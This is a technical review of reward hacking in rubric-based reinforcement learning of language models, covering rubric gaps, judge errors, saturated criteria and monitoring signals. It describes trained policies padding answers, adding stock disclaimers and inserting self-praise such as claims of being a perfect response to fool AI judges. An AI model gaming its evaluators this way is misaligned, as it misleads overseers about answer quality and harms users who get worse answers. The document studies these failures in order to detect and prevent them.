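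$$\|g_U - g_R\| \;\le\; \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\|S\|^2}\,\sqrt{\operatorname{Var}(Y)} \;\le\; \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\|S\|^2}\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[Y^2]} \;\le\; \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\|S\|^2}\;\sum_{k\ \text{missing}} |w_k|$$

The last step holds because each missing criterion adds either nothing or its full weight, so the size of $Y$ cannot exceed the sum of the absolute values of those weights. Rezaei and colleagues print equals signs in the last two steps, where only "less than or equal to" is justified, but their result still follows.

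The error therefore has an upper limit proportional to the total missing weight, but it may be far below that limit. For a single missing criterion worth 5 points, the standard deviation of $Y$ is $5\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is 0.50 when the fault occurs in 1% of answers and 2.45 when it occurs in 60%. The missing weight is 5 in both cases, so the limit doesn't change as the fault spreads and makes a harmless omission serious.

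Lowering the bound can also make the update worse. Suppose a rubric is missing two criteria, +5 for useful detail and −5 for rambling, and the current policy's answers always contain both or neither. The missing scores cancel out, so $Y$ is always zero and the update is exactly right. If an author adds only the criterion for detail, the missing weight falls from 10 to 5, but the update now rewards rambling. A rubric made mostly of presence criteria risks this kind of error.

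Rezaei and colleagues use the bound to motivate adding criteria during training. They describe their method as a step toward tightening the bound, not as a way to recover the full set of true criteria. The derivation assumes that the judge makes no mistakes, the weights are right, and the algorithm doesn't rescale rewards the way GRPO does.

### When qualities compete

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, adapt an economic model of employees whose employer measures only part of their work. An AI system divides a fixed budget of effort among several qualities, and its evaluators measure only some of them. A number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 expresses how far the system follows the evaluation instead of what its designers really want. If $w_i$ is the true value of quality $i$ and $r_i$ is its weight in the evaluation, the system behaves as if the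 quality were worth

$$\tilde w_i = \begin{cases}\lambda r_i + (1-\lambda) w_i & \text{if the evaluation measures it}\\ (1-\lambda) w_i & \text{if not}\end{cases}$$

Suppose two qualities are equally valuable but only one is measured, with $\lambda = 0.5$ and all weights equal to 1. If the amount of each quality is the square root of the effort spent on it, the ideal split of 100 units of effort is 50 to 50, but the system spends 80 on the measured quality and 20 on the unmeasured one.

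Wang and Huang prove that an unmeasured quality never gets more effort than would be ideal, and usually gets less. They call reward hacking inevitable on this basis, but the proof doesn't show that the quality gets worse during training. If the system spent 10 units of effort on it before training and 20 after, that is an improvement, even if 20 is still below the ideal.

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) reach a stronger conclusion, but they assume more. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world but gives a machine a goal that includes only some of them. All the attributes draw on shared resources. If the machine's optimization settles at a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If one were any higher, the machine could still shift some resources from it to an included attribute and do better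 on its goal.

Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Total utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement and diversity are costly to measure, and well-being is extremely hard to measure. The designers include only revenue and engagement in the goal. Suppose the site starts with 1 each for revenue and engagement and 7 each for diversity and well-being, and the machine raises the first pair equally while lowering the second pair equally:

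| Stage | Revenue, engagement | Diversity, well-being | Goal given to the machine | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 each | 7 each | 2 | 16 |
| Midpoint | 5 each | 5 each | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.07 each | 0 each | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The incomplete goal helps at first because the site has too little revenue and engagement, but it does damage later. Utility stops falling at 14.1 because pushing diversity or well-being below zero would free no more resources. In other settings the loss can be much larger. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that complete optimization brings utility down to any given level, however low, or below it, if some attribute the goal leaves out can fall far enough. The proof assumes that a large enough change to the world in any direction is either impossible or undesirable, as when people value each extra unit of an attribute less than the one before.

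Rubric training meets only some of the theorem's conditions:

| Condition | In rubric training |
|---|---|
| Attributes draw on shared resources | Often true, because answers have limited length and readers have limited patience, but a true statement need not take more space than a false one |
| More of a mentioned attribute always improves the goal | Not strictly true, because meeting a yes-or-no criterion twice earns nothing extra |
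| Optimization is complete | Untrue, because runs stop early and many penalize drift from the starting model |
| An unmentioned attribute can fall very low | Often true, because one dangerous sentence can make an answer worse than none |

The theorem shows how a goal can be useful at first and harmful later, but it doesn't prove that a particular training run will end badly.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show how updating the goal can help. They define an attribute's sensitivity as the utility gained per unit of resource used on it. In the example, a goal that mentions revenue and engagement is right at the start, when they are more sensitive, but wrong past the midpoint, when diversity and well-being are more sensitive. If the person keeps updating the goal to cover the most sensitive attributes, utility is guaranteed to rise until the sensitivities are equal. The guarantee requires a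 machine that wastes no resources and changes the world slowly compared with the updates, and a person who knows the sensitivities.

The experimental evidence on competition is mixed. In one of Mahmoud and colleagues' medical runs, ratings on a seven-point scale rose by 1.07 for completeness and fell by 2.91 for conciseness, 1.10 for relevance and 0.85 for factual correctness. Limited space can explain the drop in conciseness. The drop in correctness more likely came from the number of claims, since each additional claim could be wrong. In *Autorubric*'s run, by contrast, performance did not fall on eight of the nine types of instruction in a separate test, and it rose by 4.5 percentage points on punctuation. But the test covered instructions that programs can check, many of them about format, and training on one kind of format may help with others.

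### When criteria stop separating answers

A fixed rubric can also become incomplete as its criteria saturate, meaning that nearly every answer meets them. A saturated criterion may still describe a good answer correctly, but it no longer separates good answers from better ones.

Even before training, the policy failed some criteria in *DRACO*'s fixed rubric far more often than others. It failed "Protects secret values" in 81.8% of rollouts and "Uses allowed tools only" in 2.8%. If failures of the second criterion were independent and equally likely in every task, about 80% of groups of eight rollouts would contain none, and the criterion would give GRPO no training signal in those groups. *DRACO*'s method drops such criteria from the reward.

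Saturation can also amplify mistakes. Suppose eight rollouts all deserve the same score, but a judge error gives one of them an extra 0.01. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so that rollout gets an advantage of 2.65, the same as if it had scored 0.50 more than the others. As more criteria become saturated, judge errors, and faults that happen to earn a point, determine more of the updates.

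In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang and colleagues explain why errors among the best-scoring answers matter most. They measure an answer's true quality by its rank among the starting policy's answers, from 0 to 1. They assume that the scores only rearrange these ranks, so scores are also spread evenly from 0 to 1. Let $q(u)$ be the true quality of the answers that score $u$. For the fully optimized policy, average quality is then a weighted average of $q$:

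$$\int_0^1 q(u)\,\omega(u)\,du, \qquad \omega(u) = \frac{e^{u/\beta}}{\int_0^1 e^{v/\beta}\,dv}$$

The weight $\omega(u)$ grows exponentially with the score, so the highest scores count most. A smaller $\beta$ means stronger optimization. With $\beta = 0.1$, the trained policy draws 63% of its answers from those that scored in the top tenth before training. The next table uses the formula to compare correct scores with scores that rank half of the answers in reverse order.

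| β | All scores correct | Worst half reversed | Best half reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| 0.2 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.51 |

Errors in scoring the worst half of outputs barely reduce quality once optimization is strong. With errors in the best half, quality improves at first and then falls back toward 0.5, the average before training. The formula applies to errors near the top whatever their cause, but it doesn't account for ties, which are common with rubrics.

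The remedy is to write criteria that break ties between excellent answers. GPT-4.1 drafts a rubric from the prompt, then receives the two best-scoring answers from a pool and revises the rubric to separate them. The process can repeat. In one example, two answers correctly diagnosed a dangerous blood clot behind the eye and tied at 18 points out of 20, but only one called for urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis. The revised rubric included a criterion for that, and the scores became 25 and 22 out of 27.

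Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base using several kinds of rubric. The "good" answers in the comparisons came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the "great" ones from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the diverse set from 16 leading models. All results are percentages.

| Rubric | Win rate, health | HealthBench | Win rate, finance | PRBench finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafted from the prompt | 21.7 | 30.0 | 37.2 | 26.9 |
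| Revised with one pair of good answers | 22.4 | 29.1 | 39.1 | 26.9 |
| Revised with one pair of great answers | 26.5 | 31.6 | 42.2 | 28.4 |
| Revised with four pairs of great, diverse answers | 34.4 | 35.1 | 49.6 | 30.2 |

The win rates probably overstate the benefit, because GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and picked the winners. Zhang and colleagues chose this design to isolate the effect of the comparison answers. The full method gained about 5 points on HealthBench and about 3 on PRBench, which are better evidence because experts wrote their criteria. Several of the researchers work at Scale AI, which gives them an interest in the result.

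Even after revision, the rubrics agreed with GPT-4.1's preferences less often on strong answers than on weaker ones. The draft rubrics agreed on 66.2% of pairs of weaker answers but only 40.3% of pairs of stronger ones. Full revision raised these figures to 69.8% and 47.9%. Ties counted as wrong, so a figure below 50% doesn't mean the rubrics did worse than guessing. In longer training runs, policies trained on draft rubrics, or on rubrics revised only once, peaked early and then declined quickly. Those trained on the fully revised rubrics kept their gains much longer but also showed over-optimization late in training. Revising a rubric by comparing better answers before training delays over-optimization, but the rubric stays fixed during training, so a policy whose answers become as good as the comparison answers may saturate the new criteria too.

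### Can a catch-all criterion complete the list?

An author could try to avoid all this by adding a general criterion such as "The answer contains nothing misleading," which covers every misleading statement, including those nobody has thought of. With similar criteria for relevance, brevity and any other quality that matters, the rubric would in theory leave nothing out.

But the catch-all leaves the judge to decide what counts as misleading. The judge must find the faults, check the facts and decide how much emphasis is too much. A rubric was supposed to break that overall judgment into explicit steps. In the RIFT list's terms, the criterion is subjective and ungrounded.

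During training, its effect depends on which faults the judge notices. Suppose a fault helps an answer earn 2 points elsewhere, and the catch-all deducts 5 points whenever the judge spots it. If the judge notices 70% of wrong doses, a wrong dose costs 3.5 points on average and earns 2, so training discourages it. If the judge notices only 20% of subtle exaggerations, an exaggeration costs 1 point and earns 2, so training encourages it. In general, for a penalty of $w$ and a gain of $g$, the catch-all works against a fault only if

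$$w\,(c - a) > g$$

where $c$ is the share of faulty answers that the judge flags and $a$ is the share of sound answers that it flags by mistake. Training removes the faults the judge can see and keeps profitable ones that it misses. The catch-all has turned a rubric gap into a judge error.

A policy may also learn to influence the judge. Rezaei and colleagues cite earlier research in which models praised their own answers, with lines such as "The following advice is the most relevant", and often convinced the judge. Self-praise is more likely to satisfy a general criterion about relevance than one that requires a particular fact.

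Writing the criterion more precisely brings back the gap between what it measures and what its writer meant. In their instructions for drafting rubrics, Rezaei and colleagues reject "Response is too verbose" and recommend "Response is less than 500 words long". Any judge can apply the second version, but it passes a padded answer of 490 words and fails a useful one of 510. Zhang and colleagues likewise reject "the response must be accurate" as too vague in their instructions.

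A catch-all criterion can still be worth including, especially with a strong judge, although Rezaei and colleagues' trial of universal criteria had mixed results. The catch-all works best alongside specific penalties for known errors, so that only other errors are left to the judge's discretion. A developer can also require the judge to quote each sentence it penalizes, which makes false alarms easier to spot. If the judge keeps flagging the same problem, the developer can add a specific criterion for it.

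## What policies learn to do against a fixed rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues measured both judge errors and rubric gaps in four training runs. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 12,519 medical prompts and, separately, on 19,806 science prompts. The rubrics came from RubricHub, where models had drafted them, and stayed fixed throughout training. In each domain, they trained one policy with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another with a strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B. Each run used 16 rollouts per prompt and five passes through the data.

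A panel of three leading models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the policies' answers for evaluation, and its grades were never used as rewards. The panel counts a criterion as met only if all three models agree that it is.

The two training judges differed most in how often they gave undeserved credit. On the untrained model's answers, GPT-4o-mini did so on 10.3% of medical criteria and 19.8% of science criteria, about two to four times as often as GPT-OSS-120B. GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria, while GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92.1% in both domains. Developers still use weak judges because they are much cheaper to run.

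### New credit that the panel rejects

A policy can improve and exploit its judge at the same time, and a rising score doesn't show how much of each is happening. The study therefore looks only at new credit. Every 25 training steps, the policy answered the same 300 test prompts, and the researchers noted which criteria the training judge now credited but had not credited at the previous checkpoint. The exploitation rate is the share of this new credit, by weight, that the whole panel rejects:

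$$E_t = \frac{\sum_{c \in F_t} w_c}{\sum_{c \in C_t} w_c}$$

Here $C_t$ is the set of criteria, across all test prompts, that the training judge newly credits at checkpoint $t$. $F_t$ is the subset that all three panel judges reject, and $w_c$ is the weight of criterion $c$. Suppose the training judge newly credits three criteria for the dizzy patient: urgent care after fainting (8 points), telling the prescriber (6) and explaining the drop in blood pressure (5). If the panel rejects only the last, the exploitation rate is 5/19, or 26%.

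| Domain | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | rises from 39% to 65% | stays between 15% and 21% |
| Science | rises from 63% to 75% | stays between 19% and 28% |

Mistakes are more common in new credit than in credit as a whole, because a verdict that flips by chance between two checkpoints also counts as new. The 39% at the start therefore doesn't mean that GPT-4o-mini got 39% of its verdicts wrong.

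The rate may have risen to 65% because the policy was earning more false credit, or because it was running out of real improvements. If the panel rejects 39 of 100 points of new credit, the rate is 39%. If it later rejects 39 of only 60 points, the rate is 65%, even though the amount of false credit hasn't changed. The rate alone can't distinguish these cases, but the researchers also counted the false credits, and in the weak-judge runs the number grew during training.

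Training with the weak judge still improved the medical policy. Its panel score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450, while the training judge's score kept rising almost to the end. Results were similar on HealthBench, whose physicians' criteria were not used in training. The weak-judge policy went from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200 and fell back to 0.277 by step 450. The strong-judge policy reached 0.319 at step 350 and finished at 0.316. Mahmoud and colleagues write that the weak-judge policy lost 25% of its gain, but the loss calculated from their own scores is 19%.

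Larger policies were no more resistant. The 14B and 32B policies, trained on the medical prompts with the weak judge, also began near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points. They earned higher panel scores than the 7B policy, so they learned more of what the rubrics required while gaining false credit at a similar rate.

These results depend on the panel, and the evidence for its accuracy is limited. In each field, experts had marked about 3,200 answer-criterion pairs as pass or fail. The panel's members scored a macro-F1 of 0.79 to 0.81 against these labels. GPT-OSS-120B, the strong training judge, scored 0.80, and GPT-4o-mini scored 0.76 in medicine and 0.75 in science. The experts' labels therefore don't show that the panel is more accurate than the strong judge. The panel's advantage is that no policy had trained against its mistakes.

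The experts had also graded answers from GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, neither of which was trained on these rubrics. A panel that grades those answers well might still misjudge the long, dense answers of a trained policy. *Rubric Dropout* raises the same concern about its own reference judge, whose errors could change as the policy changes.

Mahmoud and colleagues call the exploitation rate a lower bound because a credit counts as exploitation only if every panel member rejects it. But the panel's unanimous verdicts matched the experts no better than its individual members did, so some unanimous rejections are probably wrong, and the rate is better read as a cautious estimate. Measuring it is also expensive because three leading models must grade every criterion at every checkpoint, so the researchers propose a cheaper warning sign based on the policy's own probabilities.

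### Higher rubric scores, worse answers

The strong judge made few errors, so its medical run is the best place to look for the effect of rubric gaps. On 500 medical prompts, the three panel judges compared the final policy's answers with those of the untrained model. When they could see the rubric, they preferred the final policy's answer on 85.8% of the prompts. In a second comparison without the rubric, they rated each answer on five qualities and overall, and preferred the untrained model's answer on 78.4% of the prompts.

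Judging with the rubric and judging without it often produced different winners for the same pair of answers. Both methods gave a majority winner on 432 prompts. On 304 of these, the judges chose the trained policy when they used the rubric and the untrained model when they didn't. The opposite happened on eight. Errors in applying the rubric are unlikely to explain this, because the panel itself applied it here.

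The next table gives the average rubric-free ratings on a scale from 1 to 7. The last column comes from repeating the comparison on HealthBench prompts. Some changes are off by 0.01 from the differences between the ratings shown because of rounding.

| Quality | Untrained | Trained | Change | Change on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 | −0.42 |
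| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 | −1.38 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 | −0.27 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 | −0.24 |

The ratings partly reflect the judges' instructions, under which a long list with several errors should score lower than a shorter answer with none. The instructions also defined factual correctness by the number of errors, with a 5 for one or two minor errors and a 3 for three or four. If 5% of claims are wrong, an answer with 20 claims contains one error and an answer with 60 contains three. The longer answer then scores two points lower, although its claims are just as reliable. This rule is defensible because a patient who reads the longer answer sees more false statements, but other researchers could reasonably have chosen a different one. The study's rubric-free judges worked without the prompt's rubric but had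 general criteria of their own. The study also has no human preferences between the trained and untrained answers.

On HealthBench, the disagreement was much smaller. Of the 718 prompts where both methods had a majority winner, the judges preferred the trained policy on 68% with the rubric and the untrained model on 57% without it. Mahmoud and colleagues link the smaller effects to HealthBench's rubrics, which give more weight to avoiding errors. But those rubrics can't explain why the rubric-free ratings fell less, because the policy never trained on them and the judges giving those ratings didn't see them. More likely, the ratings fell less because the policy padded these answers less. Its average answer grew to 1.7 times its original length on HealthBench, compared with 2.8 times on the study's own medical prompts.

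Rubric-free judges also preferred the untrained model in the other three runs. Overall ratings in medicine fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and 0.95 with the strong one. In science they fell by 1.65 and 0.31. The strong judge thus prevented more than half of the decline in medicine and about four fifths of it in science.

The researchers trained each combination of policy, domain and judge only once, so some of these differences could be due to chance in training. Their confidence intervals cover only the choice of test prompts. A later paper, *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B three times each, with different random seeds, using RubricHub's medical prompts and rubrics. It tested them on HealthBench's detailed criteria, which were written for each conversation, and on a shorter set of criteria that physicians had agreed on. One of the agreed criteria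 is whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly.

The 4B model's score rose from 26.6 to 32.1 on the detailed criteria but fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on the consensus criteria, with a variation of only about 2 points between seeds. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the trained policy replied with almost 11,000 characters and failed both consensus criteria for the case, one of which is that the reply should not bury the referral in a long text. In its reply to another prompt, the advice to call 911 first appeared after 2,165 characters.

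The same project shows how much rubric-free verdicts can depend on the judge. The table gives the share of decided comparisons in which each of two judges preferred the untrained 4B model.

| Domain | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | 0.0% | 1.4% |

In medicine, both judges preferred the untrained model, which supports Mahmoud and colleagues' main result. But DeepSeek-V4-Pro's figure varied by about 13 points between seeds, so another training run might have changed the 78.4% noticeably. In science, the two judges gave opposite verdicts, and a fall of 0.31 points in a single run is weak evidence. In writing, both judges nearly always preferred the trained policy. Training on a fixed rubric can therefore make answers better overall, and medicine may be an unusually bad case.

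### What the rubrics paid for

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the trained policy's answers got worse because the rubrics mostly rewarded adding content. They used a language model to sort 12,956 criteria from 500 medical rubrics by what the judge had to check. Criteria that check whether something is present carried 90.2% of the weight, those that check whether something is absent carried 8.6%, and the rest carried 1.1%. No criterion had a negative weight.

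| What the criterion checks | Share of weight | Met before training | Met after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| States a specific fact | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| Lists several items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Has a certain style or format | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| Includes a safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Mentions a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| **All presence criteria** | **90.2%** | **27.6%** | **42.5%** |
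| Avoids something unwanted | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
| Makes no false statements | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
| **All absence criteria** | **8.6%** | **51.6%** | **49.6%** |

The largest gain was on safety disclaimers. A policy can add "consult a healthcare provider" to almost any medical answer without any gain in medical knowledge. Progress on specific facts was slower, presumably because stating them requires that knowledge. In HealthBench, criteria that check whether something is present carry 76.1% of the weight, and criteria that check whether something is absent carry 22.5%. The policy improved on the presence criteria there too, but hardly changed on the absence criteria.

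The 90.2% figure is easy to misread because presence criteria can also test accuracy. For example, an answer earns the points for "states that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass" only if it gets that fact right. Criteria of this kind carry over half of the presence weight. The rubrics therefore checked the facts they listed but did little to check an answer's other claims.

The researchers followed each prompt across checkpoints to see whether meeting the criteria went with longer answers. The share of presence criteria met had a correlation of 0.53 with answer length, 0.44 with the number of claims and 0.20 with the number of incorrect claims. Its correlation with the proportion of incorrect claims was about zero, which fits the idea that the policy made more mistakes mainly because it made more claims. For absence criteria, the correlation with length was about zero.

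Comparing each prompt only with itself removes differences between easy and hard prompts, but it doesn't remove trends over training. Length, claims and presence scores all increase during training, and any two quantities that increase over the same period will be correlated, even if neither affects the other. The policy might have written longer answers for some other reason and met more criteria as a by-product. A direct test would train several policies on the same prompts and vary only the share of weight on absence criteria. The study has no such runs, and it lists changes to the weights and new penalties as next steps. A finding that rubrics need more criteria also suits Scale AI's business.

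In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how each edit changed the reward, measured in points out of 100. Naming an extra item without saying anything useful about it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Recommending a needless high-risk test raised it by 0.3, since no criterion forbade the test. Deleting the most important piece of advice lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. The reward therefore favoured additions and barely penalised a serious omission, but the experiment doesn't show how much of the damage in training came from this incentive.

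The project also disputes that gaps in the rubric are the main cause. It blames the weighted sum, which lets an answer make up for missing a critical point by collecting many easy ones. The researchers kept the wording of every medical criterion and changed only how the points combine. On the physicians' consensus criteria, the 4B policy scored 26.0 under the ordinary sum, 34.9 when related criteria earned credit only if an answer met all of them, and 36.7 when the judge read the whole list and gave one overall rating. Halving the limit on answer length resulted in a score of 27.1, which suggests that brevity alone doesn't help much.

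Both changes recovered about a third of the loss or slightly more, and the policies remained well below the untrained model's 54.1. Adding up the points badly is therefore one cause, separate from judge error and missing criteria, but it doesn't explain most of the loss. Missing criteria are a plausible explanation for the rest, because even an all-or-nothing group can't penalize a needless test if none of its criteria mention one.

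### Answers that praise themselves

Padding is hard to recognize as reward hacking in a single answer, because a cautious model might also add an extra fact or disclaimer. Other projects have reported more obvious cases. In *AdvancedIF*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's Llama 4 Maverick to follow complicated instructions. Each answer earned a reward of 1 if the judge found that it met every criterion, and 0 otherwise. Early in the project, the policy began to add remarks such as "all instructions are followed" and "this is a perfect response that meets all requirements!" to its answers, and these remarks sometimes misled the judge.

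In one published example, a policy trained with an unmodified Llama 4 Maverick as its judge has to write an invitation to a child's dragon-themed party with only five exclamation marks. It writes the invitation, counts the exclamation marks, announces a correction and rewrites the text several times. When prompted for five jokes about numbers for a kindergarten class, the policy explains after most of the jokes which requirements they meet, states that all are suitable, and then restarts the list three times.

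He and colleagues responded by training the judge on human verdicts, which raised its agreement with people from an F1 score of 0.515 to 0.728, and by adding two criteria to every rubric. One requires the answer to be free of oddities such as long self-evaluations, and the other requires its last sentence to be complete. The first criterion is an absence criterion for a fault that nobody had listed before the policy displayed it.

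They report that the two criteria fully solved the problem, but the published evidence consists of examples. With the criteria, the policy tells five jokes and adds no self-evaluation. With the trained judge, the dragon invitation has no self-evaluation either, but its ten exclamation marks break the user's rule.

Self-praise also appeared in a project that used many more rubrics. *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (Huang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward system built on a varied collection of over 10,000 rubrics from people and models. It was used to train a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, which improved by 5.2% on tests of open-ended tasks. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) cites the project among several that encountered length bias, self-praise or a flattering tone during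 training.

The problem persists in *OPD Before RL* (2026), which found rollouts that claimed to be correct or to satisfy the rubric, and its judge could give them high scores. The researchers searched for such claims by keyword and had a model regrade the answers with instructions not to reward a claim by itself. But a keyword search can miss the same claim if the policy words it differently.

Self-praise involves both causes that Mahmoud and colleagues separate. The judge makes an error if it believes an answer's claim to have five exclamation marks without counting them. If the answer meets every criterion but also praises itself at length, the judge has applied the rubric correctly, and the rubric has a gap.

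### New failures or commoner ones

Self-praise seems to be a fault that the starting model lacked and the policy learned during training. If this happens regularly, even a careful author couldn't write a sufficient rubric before training. But if training mostly makes existing faults more common, an author could find many of them in advance by reading enough of the starting model's answers.

Mahmoud and colleagues found a stable mix of judge errors, which favours the second view. For each false credit, GPT-5.4 wrote one sentence explaining the training judge's mistake, and a smaller model sorted these explanations into six kinds. The examples in the table are invented for the dizzy patient case.

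| Why the judge gave false credit | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The answer meets only part of a combined criterion | 32.9% | The criterion asks for fainting and chest pain, and the answer mentions only fainting |
| The answer lists too few items | 3.1% | It gives two warning signs instead of three |
| The judge infers something the answer doesn't state | 17.9% | "Take care" counts as advice to stand up slowly |
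| The answer lacks a required reason or qualification | 16.6% | It says to call the prescriber but not why |
| The answer makes a related but different point | 8.3% | It says the drug causes tiredness instead of dizziness |
| The answer is only on the right topic | 21.1% | It discusses blood pressure but not the drop on standing |

The shares were also nearly the same for both judges, although the weak judge made about seven times as many errors. Over a third of the errors involved criteria with several parts, and an author could prevent many of those errors by splitting such criteria before training.

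However, the method was poorly suited to finding new behaviour. GPT-5.4 was instructed to describe the judge's mistake in general terms and leave out the content of the answer. Suppose a policy learns to write "this response covers all warning signs" and the judge accepts the claim. GPT-5.4 would probably record that the judge had inferred something the answer didn't state, and it would record the same thing if an untrained model's vague wording had misled the judge. The mix of judge errors could therefore stay the same even if the policy had found a new way to cause them.

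Wang and colleagues tested this more directly by planting weaknesses in the reward. In their environment, CHERRL, one judge scores the answer normally and a second adds a bonus of 0.5 whenever the answer has a chosen feature: certain words, a blessing phrase, a particular format, or self-praise. Because the researchers knew which feature earned the bonus, they could find the training step at which the policy began to exploit it. They trained Qwen3-4B on two datasets, with one planted feature per run.

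In the instruction-following runs, exploitation began at step 116 for the chosen words, step 301 for the format and step 478 for self-praise. The order depended on how strongly each feature was associated with good answers in the first 60 steps. Wang and colleagues measured this with an odds ratio, which is above 1 if a feature is more common in successful answers and below 1 if it is more common in unsuccessful ones. The ratio was 1.09 for the words, 0.86 for the format and 0.53 for self-praise. On the medical dataset, exploitation began between steps 68 and 460, again earlier for features with higher odds ratios. There were only six runs, but the pattern is plausible because ordinary training on good answers also makes the features that tend to accompany them more common, so the policy encounters the bonus sooner.

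In two of the eight runs, the policy never learned to exploit the bonus. The researchers suspect that the feature was too rare in those answers for the policy to find before training ended. Once exploitation began, it usually spread quickly, and it could hurt performance. The medical policy that learned to praise itself scored 36.1 on HealthBench, compared with 47.4 for a policy trained without a planted bonus and 42.8 for the untrained model.

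These results suggest that "new" behaviours were often present but rare at the start. Qwen3-4B could praise itself from the beginning, and did so in 95% of attempts when told to, but it seldom did so otherwise. The formula for a fully optimized policy supports a similar conclusion, because a fault that starts out a hundred times rarer needs only about twice the score advantage to become as common. To reach 60% of answers, a fault needs an advantage of $5.0\beta$ if it starts at 1 in 100, and $9.6\beta$ if it starts at 1 in 10,000.

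Rarity matters more for when a policy learns a behaviour, because the policy can't learn from it until it appears in a rollout. If each training step has 512 rollouts, a behaviour that occurs in 1 of every 10,000 rollouts appears about once every 20 steps. Common habits can spread almost at once. In repeat runs for *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the 4B policy's score on the physicians' consensus criteria fell from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 steps and was 23.8 at step 300.

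An author who reads a few hundred of the starting model's answers will probably see padding, needless disclaimers and half-met criteria, and can write or reword criteria to address these faults. Self-praise will probably not appear in those answers, so the author has little reason to write a criterion against it until the policy starts producing it.

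## Detecting and slowing exploitation without changing the rubric

Some faults appear only after training starts, and the training score won't reveal them, so a developer has to log other signals alongside it:

| Signal | How often | What it catches | What it misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of scores, answer length, variety of wording | Every step | Stalled learning, padding, templates | Whether the answers are good | Almost nothing |
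| Stronger judge, same rubric | Every 20–25 steps | Judge errors | Rubric gaps | About 20 times the training judge's price per answer |
| Self-internalization gap | Every 25 steps | Stalled progress on the rubric | Rubric gaps | Computing time, no judge |
| Different criteria, written separately | Every 50 steps, more often at first | Some rubric gaps | Faults that neither list covers | One judge call per answer |
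| Rubric-free comparison | Every 50–100 steps | Rubric gaps | Faults that judges overlook | Six calls per prompt with three judges |
| Human reading | Every 100 steps and after any alarm | Unfamiliar behaviour | Rare faults | About 2.5 hours for 30 answers |

The intervals of 20 to 25 steps follow published runs. The longer ones are suggestions, and the reading time assumes five minutes per answer.

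### Before the run and at every step

A developer can sometimes predict which weakness a policy will exploit first. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a small Qwen model on maths problems with a language model as the judge. They measured how often the starting model produced each of 14 worthless patterns, such as a lone bracket, and how often the judge accepted each one. A pattern's exposure is the product of these two rates and the number of rollouts per step, which gives the expected number of rewarded copies per step.

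With 256 rollouts, a pattern that occurs in 2% of answers and that the judge wrongly accepts 60% of the time has an exposure of 3.1, compared with 0.5 for one that occurs in 0.2% and is wrongly accepted 90% of the time. The policy exploited a pattern in 12 of the main runs, and the first one it exploited always had the highest exposure. In only six of those runs was it also the pattern with the highest acceptance rate.

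Exploitation occurred only on hard prompts, where a false credit is often the only reward in its group and so gets a large advantage. That is a reason to track hard prompts separately. But the researchers had to plant the patterns in the starting model because they were otherwise too rare to spread, and the judge compared answers with a reference instead of a rubric. The method also covers only patterns that someone has listed.

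Once training begins, the easiest signals to collect come from the run itself. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, recommends logging entropy (how varied the policy's word choices are), the standard deviation of rewards, and drift from the reference model. It advises setting thresholds before the run, and reports that most failed runs show trouble in such signals 30 to 100 steps before the reward visibly goes wrong. In reward hacking, however, the reward may look normal throughout.

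In *Rubric Dropout*, entropy was lower in a run whose quality declined. An 8-billion-parameter policy trained on science rubrics had an average entropy of 0.295 late in training, compared with 0.347 for a similar policy that held its quality better. Every late answer from the first policy also hit the length limit. The entropy averages cover steps 300 to 600, after quality had peaked, so they don't show that entropy would have given an early warning.

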